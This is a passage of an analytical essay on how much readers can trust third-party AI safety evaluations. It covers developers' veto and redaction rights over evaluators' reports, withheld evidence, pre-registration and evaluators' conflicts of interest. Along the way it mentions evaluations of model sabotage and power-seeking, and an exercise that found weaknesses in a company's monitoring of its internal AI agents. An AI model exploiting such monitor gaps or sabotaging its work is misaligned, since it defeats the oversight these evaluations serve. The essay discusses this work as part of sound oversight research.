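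If METR is telling the truth, Anthropic didn't delete a damaging passage, and METR didn't reverse a conclusion after Anthropic objected to it. Because METR disclosed the veto, readers can also ask whether Anthropic blocked any earlier review. A published review can't show that, so METR would need to state separately whether it had ever happened.

Readers also can't judge the size of the changes described as minor. The change to the methodology probably improved the review, since Anthropic's staff know their own systems well. But a new method can produce a different result, so an evaluator who changes a method at the developer's suggestion should publish the results from both versions.

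The hardest problem is self-censorship before the developer sees the draft. An evaluator who expects a veto may leave out a criticism, and can then truthfully report that the developer removed nothing. Suppose an evaluator with the good test softens one in three bad findings so much that readers think the report is clean. Readers then recognise a dangerous model only 60% of the time, and the chance of a problem after a clean report rises from 2.4% to 9%, even though the developer has done nothing.

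Fear of a veto seems to have had little effect on METR's review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An evaluator who badly feared a veto would probably have chosen milder words, though nobody outside METR can know whether it considered harsher ones.

Evaluators could lodge the first complete draft with a trusted third party, who could later confirm how much it had changed. That would expose pressure applied after the developer read the draft, but it wouldn't reveal what the authors had already decided to leave out. Removing the veto would help more, because the authors would have one less reason to be cautious. METR expected different terms for its later work, since Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before announcing its new approach to evaluators.

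### Transluce's terms with OpenAI, line by line

Transluce published its terms on 13 November 2026, before its pilot at OpenAI started. Readers could learn about the restrictions before anyone knew whether the findings would be embarrassing, which makes it harder to change the description of the terms later to suit the findings.

| Term | Consequence for readers |
|---|---|
| Transluce may request more access, OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports each decision | They can see which questions remained open because of a refusal |
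| OpenAI pays for computing power and supplies devices and workspace, but pays neither Transluce nor its staff | Transluce has no fee to lose, though it relies on OpenAI's equipment |
| OpenAI approves the embedded staff in advance | They need to know whether OpenAI turned anyone down, and why |
| OpenAI sees the report early and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information | Evidence may be missing, but Transluce can disclose whether this meaningfully affected its conclusions |
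| Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models | The public findings will omit at least one model that Transluce examined |
| Disputes go to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and a board committee | People outside the company's management can hear a complaint |
| The committee receives the complete, unredacted findings | Somebody other than the two parties can compare the full version with the public one |

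Transluce keeps editorial control, so OpenAI can't rewrite its conclusions. It is less clear whether Transluce can refuse when OpenAI asks for redactions. OpenAI's right to "request" them could mean that Transluce is free to refuse, but Transluce lists this right as an important restriction that could limit the evidence it shares, which suggests that refusing would be difficult. Disagreements can go as far as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce's announcement doesn't specify who decides if the two sides still disagree.

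The ban on results about internal-only models could do more harm than the redactions. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception work well on every released model but fail on an internal one. It could publish only the good result. Everything in the public report would be true, but readers would trust the tests too much.

Transluce could try to warn readers that the ban had affected its conclusions, but it isn't clear whether its right to disclose the effect of OpenAI's restrictions extends that far. Even if it does, the warning would strongly suggest that an internal model had done badly, and OpenAI might object that this is itself a result about an internal-only model. It would be safer to include the same sentence in every report, whatever the findings, saying that the conclusions apply only to the released models.

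The committee can partly make up for these limits because it will know what the public version leaves out and can press OpenAI's management to act. But readers can't tell from the delivery of a report whether anyone on the committee read it closely or acted on it. The committee would help readers more by stating publicly that the public version fairly represents the complete one, which it could do without revealing secrets.

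### How other terms compare

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over the METR team that moved into its offices in October. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. That sounds narrower than the right METR described three weeks later in its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had begun that assessment in August, so an older agreement may have governed it. EconoTimes and METR could also be describing the same right in different words. The difference matters because a power to remove trade secrets from a finding is much weaker than a power to remove the whole finding.

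Even under the broader right, METR could still disagree with Anthropic. In the same review, it accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have objected to many of the supporting details, but the disagreement appeared in the first lines of the summary.

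Under SecureBio's published principles, a developer may identify confidential business information in a draft for SecureBio to redact, but has no authority to redact results to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also commits to saying whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. These are SecureBio's own rules, so a reader still needs to know whether the contract for a particular evaluation was consistent with them.

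The Forum's signatories ask for more than any of these arrangements clearly provides. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and prompt, unfiltered communication with companies' boards, and they want companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements. They also want a time limit on the redaction process, so that a developer can't delay a report indefinitely by arguing over redactions. They don't propose a number of days, and a 90-day limit would allow much more delay than a ten-day one.

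| Terms | What the developer may remove | Can it block the report? | What the evaluator may disclose about the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Any part | Yes | They disclosed both rights and that Anthropic had used neither |
| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | — | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
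| Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team | Certain sensitive findings | No | — |
| OpenAI's published contract excerpts | Confidential information | Yes, by refusing written approval | Nothing without permission |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, on request, and all results about internal-only models | — | The terms, the access requests and the effect of restrictions |
| SecureBio's principles | Confidential business information, but not in order to hide bad results | — | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |
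| The AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Only what protects the listed interests | No | Methods, access and the broader terms |

The Forum's letter wouldn't necessarily have prevented the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment. Anthropic said they were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, and it could argue that this falls under "critical interests in intellectual property". To resolve such a dispute, someone independent would have to decide which interests are critical.

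### Why developers want to review reports

Correcting errors is the least disputed reason for changing a report. A report that confuses two versions of a monitor could mislead the public as badly as one that omits a problem.

Security can justify removing details. SecureBio, for example, withholds biological information it considers hazardous, whether or not a developer asks it to. Security can sometimes justify a delay too. If an evaluator finds a flaw that outsiders could exploit, the developer may need a few weeks to fix it before anyone describes it publicly.

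Trade secrets are the most disputed reason. White (2026), replying for Anthropic to the House of Commons committee, described the information missing from METR's assessment as "highly commercially sensitive" and called the loss of verifiability a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Research methods that would help competitors are valuable to Anthropic. Keeping them secret may also slow a dangerous race. The company would presumably make that argument, since its chief executive has called for the industry to pace AI development. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

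Evaluators have accepted some of these arguments after seeing the material. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages redacted from the public version, and found the redactions reasonable. Lucas Sato of METR defended OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5 report, saying that METR had written the report for the public and hadn't intended it as "a robust formal oversight artifact". The distinction is fair as long as the evaluator makes it in the report. Otherwise readers may well mistake a voluntary publication for the result of an official inspection.

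Developers can meet all these needs without a veto. They can correct errors through comments, protect secrets through specific redactions, and use a short delay to repair flaws. Beyond that, a veto mainly protects the developer's reputation. The best argument for a veto is that a nervous company may refuse to admit evaluators without one, and the October review might not have existed otherwise. An evaluator may reasonably accept a veto for a first, lightweight review, but it becomes much harder to defend when governments or the public start to rely on the results.

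Even justified redactions are a bigger problem for readers in this field than in one with established methods. Cotra points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could simply verify. An evaluator's conclusion therefore depends heavily on judgment, which readers can't check without the evidence.

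None of the developers' reasons supports keeping the terms secret. An evaluator can disclose that a company was entitled to remove trade secrets without revealing any of them. If a contract contains sensitive details, such as the name of an unreleased model, the evaluator can publish a summary that omits them.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

A developer can also affect a report before it is drafted, through its rules on what employees may tell evaluators. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him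 no further details. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI gave a different account. It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI said this in an internal memo and a public statement after the researchers published a letter.

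The public statements don't settle who is right. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job even if he broke a rule about what to share, and OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information or the rule. The three wrote in their letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety at the company. That could happen whichever account is right. An employee who doesn't know what they're allowed to share may tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may never find out what it missed.

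In the Forum's letter, the signatories want companies to allow candid one-on-one conversations with staff and to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. They don't ask for the same protection for employees who speak to evaluators. An evaluator who relies on interviews should therefore report what the company told its staff they could discuss, whether managers could find out who had spoken, and whether the company had promised in writing not to punish anyone for speaking.

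### Wording that readers can use

An evaluator can describe its publication terms in a few sentences. For an imaginary report, they might read:

> The developer read this report 14 days before publication. It could comment on any part and could require us to remove security details and customers' data. It could not block the report or delay it further. It asked for nine changes, and we made six, all factual corrections. It also required two redactions, which we have marked in the text. Neither affects our conclusions. We are free to publish the contract.

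The sentence about what the developer could not do is as important as the others because it makes clear that the list of rights is complete. Without it, readers might wonder whether the evaluator had mentioned the harmless terms and left out a veto.

An evaluator who has signed a secrecy clause may be unable to publish any of this. A standing policy that lists the terms the evaluator never accepts would help, if the evaluator adopts it before signing any contract. Readers could then rule out a veto or a ban on unfavourable findings without seeing the contract.

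## What was redacted or never published

Readers who know that a developer had the right to redact a report still need to know what is missing from it. The omission could be a piece of evidence, a conclusion, the results of a whole test, or a test that the developer never allowed. Each should affect a reader's beliefs differently.

### Four kinds of missing content

When a developer redacts evidence but leaves the conclusion, readers learn what the evaluator thinks but have to take it on trust. This matters most when the evaluator had to weigh conflicting evidence instead of applying a standard method.

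A redacted conclusion can badly mislead readers if nothing shows that it was removed. Someone reading a report about four risks may assume that the evaluator had no concerns about a fifth, when it had serious concerns that it couldn't publish. Even a bare statement that the evaluator reached a conclusion it isn't allowed to publish would stop readers from assuming that it found no other problems.

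Tests that an evaluator ran but didn't report create the selection problem described earlier, in which one null result picked from five is almost no evidence. The evaluator may have an innocent reason for leaving them out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, drew partly on preliminary, unreleased results from several of METR's own evaluations. Because METR said so, readers know that part of its opinion rests on unpublished work and can ask for the results later.

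A developer's refusal to allow a test can be informative even though it leaves no result to hide, especially if the test would have examined the developer's own records. The developer usually knows what those records contain, whereas it can't be sure how a new model will do on an evaluator's private test. Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic had published its own figures in September. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, they put safety's share of research computing power at 6% in one week of July. METR's check might have shown whether that week was typical.

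How much a cancellation should worry readers depends on why developers cancel such checks. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has seriously overstated its safety work. If companies that have done so would cancel the check 60% of the time, and honest ones 20% of the time, a cancellation raises the reader's estimate to 43%. If both would cancel equally often, for example because staff were busy, the estimate stays at 20%. The evaluator should therefore publish the developer's reason for cancelling and the date.

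### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. It interviewed staff and examined a large amount of internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes figures on the main stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models and didn't receive them.

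Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. Scores for Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally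 well.

When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since been catching up, but it may be too low if the rivals' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

| Question | METR's answer | Uncertainty | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | About twice as fast | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | Mainly the benchmark trend |
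| How much faster are benchmark scores rising? | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods | Most of the analysis |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | Substantial | Some remarks by staff and informal polls |
| Will anything slow it in the next 12 months? | No clear bottleneck | METR changed its view several times | Very little |

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's table of what it saw but couldn't describe lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish the benchmark trend, including unreleased models, and some of what staff had told it. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which illustrates how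 a company may let an evaluator publish much weaker evidence than it redacts.

The hidden evidence doesn't seem to have narrowed METR's main estimate much. The published benchmark analysis allows for an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9, while METR's overall range, after seeing everything, was about 1.3 to three. These aren't strictly comparable, because METR's overall range is a judgment about what would surprise it. Still, a reader who distrusts METR's judgment can say nearly as much as METR about the size of the acceleration, but far less about its cause or whether it will continue, the questions that matter most for deciding whether to slow AI development.

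Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which also bears on how far readers should trust its findings. An evaluator that changes its mind after seeing private evidence is more convincing than one that finds what it predicted. Evaluators could write down an estimate before they see the private data and publish it beside the final one. The difference would show how far the data had moved them without revealing any of it.

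Others quickly used METR's estimate. Chan and Huamani (2026) put the doubling in the first sentence of their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Five days after publication, six forecasters at the AI Futures Project used METR's finding in their own model. According to Globaia, all six now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgment of its best people. METR itself wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

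### Evidence that disappears into a summary

A developer can withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had a section on automated research with no marked redactions for METR to assess. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests of the model's research ability and a survey of staff who used it. Anthropic gave only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest.

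METR (2026) found that Anthropic, in one of those summaries, had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. The mistake affected only one response, but METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. Ordinary readers could not have found the mistake, because the summary didn't show that anyone had left a question blank.

The August report shows how a true sentence can leave readers with the wrong impression. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read for its companion review and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".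 Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic can fairly reply that the public sentence matched its best guess. But a reader who saw only that sentence could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company thought a figure above two was plausible. An error of a few hundredths is also much smaller than the uncertainty in any such measure. The public report should have given both the estimate and its uncertainty, as the private one did, and neither number would obviously have helped a competitor.

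METR handled such a case well in its review of the February report by giving two verdicts. Based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Readers could see that the conclusion was probably right but that Anthropic hadn't shown it to be. METR also published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so the criticism stayed public after the company changed its text.

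### Judging redactions by stated criteria

In October 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic showed METR the report with and without redactions and asked for public comment on what it had removed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
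- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the developer's stated reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which assured readers that Anthropic hadn't silently altered the rest. METR found that the only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned differences in capability between models. Anthropic used the redacted information to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, the final report described the kind of evidence that had persuaded METR, including an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for training.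 The report did not publish the estimate itself.

In March 2026, METR applied the same criteria to five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It also thought that the explanation for a redaction made for "public safety reasons" should have mentioned operational security. These corrections are small, but making them required access to the redacted text. Developers have less reason to mislabel redactions if they know an outsider will check the labels.

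| | October 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text Anthropic redacted | Its own | Its own | METR's |
| Scope | Relatively small | Five passages | Most of the most informative evidence |
| Justification | METR agreed | METR agreed, but questioned two labels | METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it |
| Balance | Reasonable | Reasonable, though part of one passage could have been public | Readers must rely on METR more than is ideal |
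| Materiality | Only the details about differences between models | Little influence on METR's conclusions | Central to METR's conclusions |

Readers also miss information that was shared only in private. During the March review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and some answers led METR to drop or soften a criticism. METR left a dropped criticism in the review, labelled "resolved by private correspondence", so readers could see that the published report hadn't answered it. METR also published some of what it learned. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and a test of hidden sabotage had methodological problems. Anthropic said the problems with the test had probably made the model look more capable of hidden sabotage than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly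 more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors.

In mid-October 2026, METR published a policy for its own reports under which it keeps the right to disclose whether a developer has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on redacted information. These disclosures cover materiality and part of scope, probably the two things readers need most. The policy doesn't commit METR to judging whether the redactions were justified, which would be awkward for METR because the cuts are to its own work.

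The policy works best when a single statement covers the whole document. In its May report on four developers, METR wrote that, except where it had noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore take a passage without a note to be missing nothing important to those conclusions. Sato said that OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5 evaluation had led METR to remove details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, but that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

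### When a description would give away the secret

METR warned in November that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information METR had agreed to remove. For example, if an evaluator wrote that it had removed "evidence that a shortage of training data will slow the next model", competitors would learn the most valuable part. They might learn where to look even from the heading "data shortages".

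Evaluators can reduce this problem by agreeing on broad labels, such as "forecasts" or "training methods", before they see any evidence, so that the labels can't reveal what they later find. They can then attach the relevant label to each conclusion that a redaction affects. METR did something close to this and assured readers that its table and notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

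Readers would benefit even more from knowing how the hidden evidence affected the evaluator's conclusions. An evaluator could write that the redacted material raised its estimate, or made it less certain, without describing the material. Sometimes the effect is itself secret, and the evaluator may be able to say only that a conclusion depends on something it can't describe. Readers would then at least know that they couldn't check that conclusion from the public evidence.

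### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

Medical researchers have measured how much unpublished results can distort a field. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the plans and results of their trials, including those they never publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used FDA files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

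The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, made the result look positive, and only three appeared as the FDA had judged them. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

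The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. The drugs still worked better than a placebo, so the missing trials changed only the size of the benefit. Missing results could do more damage in AI evaluation. A drug's effect is an average over many trials, but one unpublished success in getting a model to help with a biological weapon could reverse the conclusion of every published test.

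Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether authors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Most AI evaluators can publish on their own websites, so they have less excuse for leaving a result unpublished. But the 11 recast trials are as relevant to AI evaluators as the 22 missing ones. Anyone counting publications would have thought the recast trials were fully reported.

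From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a new trial unless the researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law required the results of many trials to be posted. When Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, they found 15 that the FDA hadn't judged positive. Seven of those appeared in journals as negative, compared with three of 36 in the earlier comparison. Six were unpublished, and two appeared as positive. The numbers are small and other things changed over those years, but registration probably explains some of the improvement.

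A legal duty to report results works less well without enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that should have posted results under US law. Only 41% had posted them on time, and 64% had posted them at all.

### Registering AI evaluations in advance

A register of AI evaluations would need an entry for each project before the evaluator receives the model. The entry would name the evaluator and the developer, describe the questions and main tests, define what would count as a finding, and give a deadline for the report. If the evaluator later dropped a test, it would have to explain why. Readers could then have seen Anthropic's cancelled check on computing power in the register from the start, without relying on METR to mention it.

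Developers would object to revealing unreleased models. The register could keep details of these models sealed until release, or for a fixed period such as a year if the company never releases the model. Evaluators could keep their tests private by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the test plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan. They could later show the plan to a trusted reader, who could use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

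Work meant to find unexpected problems is harder to register, because an embedded evaluator can't list in advance everything it will notice in a company's records. It can still register the project and its initial questions, then label later discoveries as unplanned. Drug researchers similarly distinguish a trial's main outcome from patterns they noticed afterwards.

The biggest obstacle to registration is that nobody can refuse to publish an unregistered AI evaluation, because developers don't need journals as medical researchers do and print favourable results in their own system cards. Governments could apply some pressure by disregarding unregistered tests when they assess a company's compliance. Evaluators could also agree not to start work until an evaluation is registered, although a developer might then hire someone less strict.

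OpenAI created a partial register by accident when it named its four embedded assessors in November, before most of the work had begun. Readers will notice if one of them never publishes a report. But a register can show only that something is missing. Turner and colleagues could say what was in the missing trials because the regulator had the results. AI evaluation has no equivalent archive, so an outsider who found an empty entry could do little except ask about it.

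### Hazardous details and California's rule

Some evidence should stay private. A list of the dangerous questions a model answered correctly, with its answers, could help someone build a weapon. Revealing where a company's monitoring has a gap could do similar harm.

The security reason for a redaction often expires. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its live systems, though METR hasn't verified this. Once someone verifies such a fix, there is much less reason to withhold the details, so a redaction made for security should have a review date.

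Anthropic's reason for most of the November redactions may last longer. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That remains true until those developers find the same methods themselves.

The best remedy is a third party who sees everything and states publicly whether the omissions matter. METR did this in 2025 and March 2026, when Anthropic was redacting its own reports. METR wrote the November report itself, so nobody outside the two organisations confirmed that it described the missing evidence fairly. A government testing body could have done so. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the evidence even if the public never did.

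A reader who compares versions of a report to check for omissions should state which versions they compared, whether they chose what to examine, and whether any omission would change a reasonable person's conclusion. They can't vouch for material that the developer never showed the evaluator.

California has written a weaker form of disclosure into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow. It must keep the unredacted information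 for five years.

The law therefore covers two of METR's four criteria, scope and justification. A developer doesn't have to say whether a redaction affects the document's conclusions, and no outsider has to read the original. The developer may also leave out the description of a redaction if it would give away the secret. The duty to keep the full text is useful because an investigator could later compare the two versions, as Turner and colleagues did with the antidepressant trials.

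The rule applies only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so it did not cover the redactions to METR's assessment. An evaluator who wants the same protections has to negotiate them. A contract could require the developer to explain each redaction and keep the original, as California does, and could also give the evaluator the right to say whether the missing material changes the conclusion.

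## Money, jobs and dependence on future access

An evaluator with complete freedom to publish may still have reasons to be lenient with a developer. Its staff may own the developer's shares or hope to work there, its donors may have made their money from the company, and it will probably want access to the next model. Even if the evaluator's staff don't notice, these interests can affect which tests they run, whether they spend another week on a suspicious result, and whether they call a risk low or moderate.

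### Payment and free computing power

A fee that depends on the findings is the most direct conflict of interest, and the AI Evaluator Forum would ban it. A fixed fee is better, but an evaluator that gets half its income from one developer still can't easily afford to lose the next contract. A report should therefore state both the terms of the fee and the developer's share of the evaluator's income.

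The Forum would also rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A large consultancy such as Accenture could fail the Forum's test if it earned a lot from installing a developer's models for its clients.

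Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. Free computing power is less worrying than cash, and refusing it could weaken the evidence by forcing the evaluator to use smaller token budgets. But an evaluator that relies on it may be unable to run the same tests after falling out with the developer. A report can state what the free tokens were worth and whether the developer could have withdrawn them.

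Under Anthropic's own criterion, evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Read literally, the requirement of operational independence would be hard for any embedded evaluator to meet, because embedded evaluators work in the company's offices on its equipment.

### Shares and donors

Individual shareholdings are easy to disclose, but a reader who learns that an evaluator owns $500,000 of a developer's stock can't tell how that affected the report. It is better to keep the evaluator off the project. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* excludes from a project anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. Such rules matter because many evaluators come from AI companies and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, usually can't sell their shares straight away.

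Donors are harder to deal with. In 2025 Transluce received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and a donor with shares in Anthropic, a competitor, could gain from bad news about OpenAI. But many of these donors presumably give because they worry about AI and want every AI company, including Anthropic, to be evaluated strictly.

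Transluce's figures are unusually informative, but the number of donors would also be useful, because losing a single donor who gave 32% of the budget would be far more serious than losing one of fifty who together gave that share. The policy also counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated. This excludes a former employee who still holds a large stake in a developer and a foundation whose money came from an investor in one.

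Such foundations pay for much of the field. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The next round of such money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on two companies' stock market listings. If it arrives, organisations that check AI companies will have more to spend when those companies' shares do well.

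*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He expects the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and replies that the structure and the public's perception of it matter as well as anyone's intentions. This is a good argument for disclosing the connections, but it isn't evidence that any of them changed a finding. That would require comparing evaluators who have such donors with evaluators who don't.

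Evaluators could also be biased towards exaggerating risks. Curi reports that some have faced attacks over their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider advanced AI a grave danger, so a sceptic might expect this bias in evaluators with that background.

### Past jobs and future ones

An evaluator who used to work at a company knows where it keeps its records and which procedures its staff ignore, but may also feel loyal to old colleagues or resent them. A report can list each evaluator's former employers, roles and leaving dates, and any shares they kept.

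Future jobs are harder to disclose because the evaluator may not know about them yet. Someone who could earn several times as much at the developer may think about working there before getting an offer. The evaluator can report whether anyone on the team discussed a job with the developer during the project, and whether that person stepped aside. It can't report a team member's private hope of being hired, or a job that someone takes six months later. The evaluator could add a note to the report if someone later joins the developer, or bar its staff from joining a company for a year after they evaluate it.

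### The wish to be invited back

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that specialises in them can't easily replace one that shuts it out. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR has over it. An evaluator can state in its report when its current access ends, who decides whether to renew it, and on what grounds the developer may end it early. Readers will then know how much the evaluator depends on the developer, though disclosure doesn't reduce that dependence.

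Evaluators don't always give in to this pressure. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report five days after Anthropic announced that METR would get employee-like access. Apollo Research made its dispute with OpenAI public while the two were still discussing access. OpenAI's reply showed its displeasure, and other evaluators may conclude from it that keeping quiet is safer. Evaluators would have less to fear if their agreements ran for several years and developers could end them only for listed reasons, such as a leak.

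### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Evaluators themselves wrote AEF-1, a standard that includes a checklist of questions about conflicts of interest. The Forum issued it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes Transluce as the Forum's founder and chair. After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the project referred him to the standard. He replied on 3 December 2026 with a list of what he considers loopholes.

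*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) begins with a parable in which a brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

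His first objection concerns jobs. The checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who have just quit, have finished a consulting contract or are considering an offer. He gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No".
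- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others. That report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.
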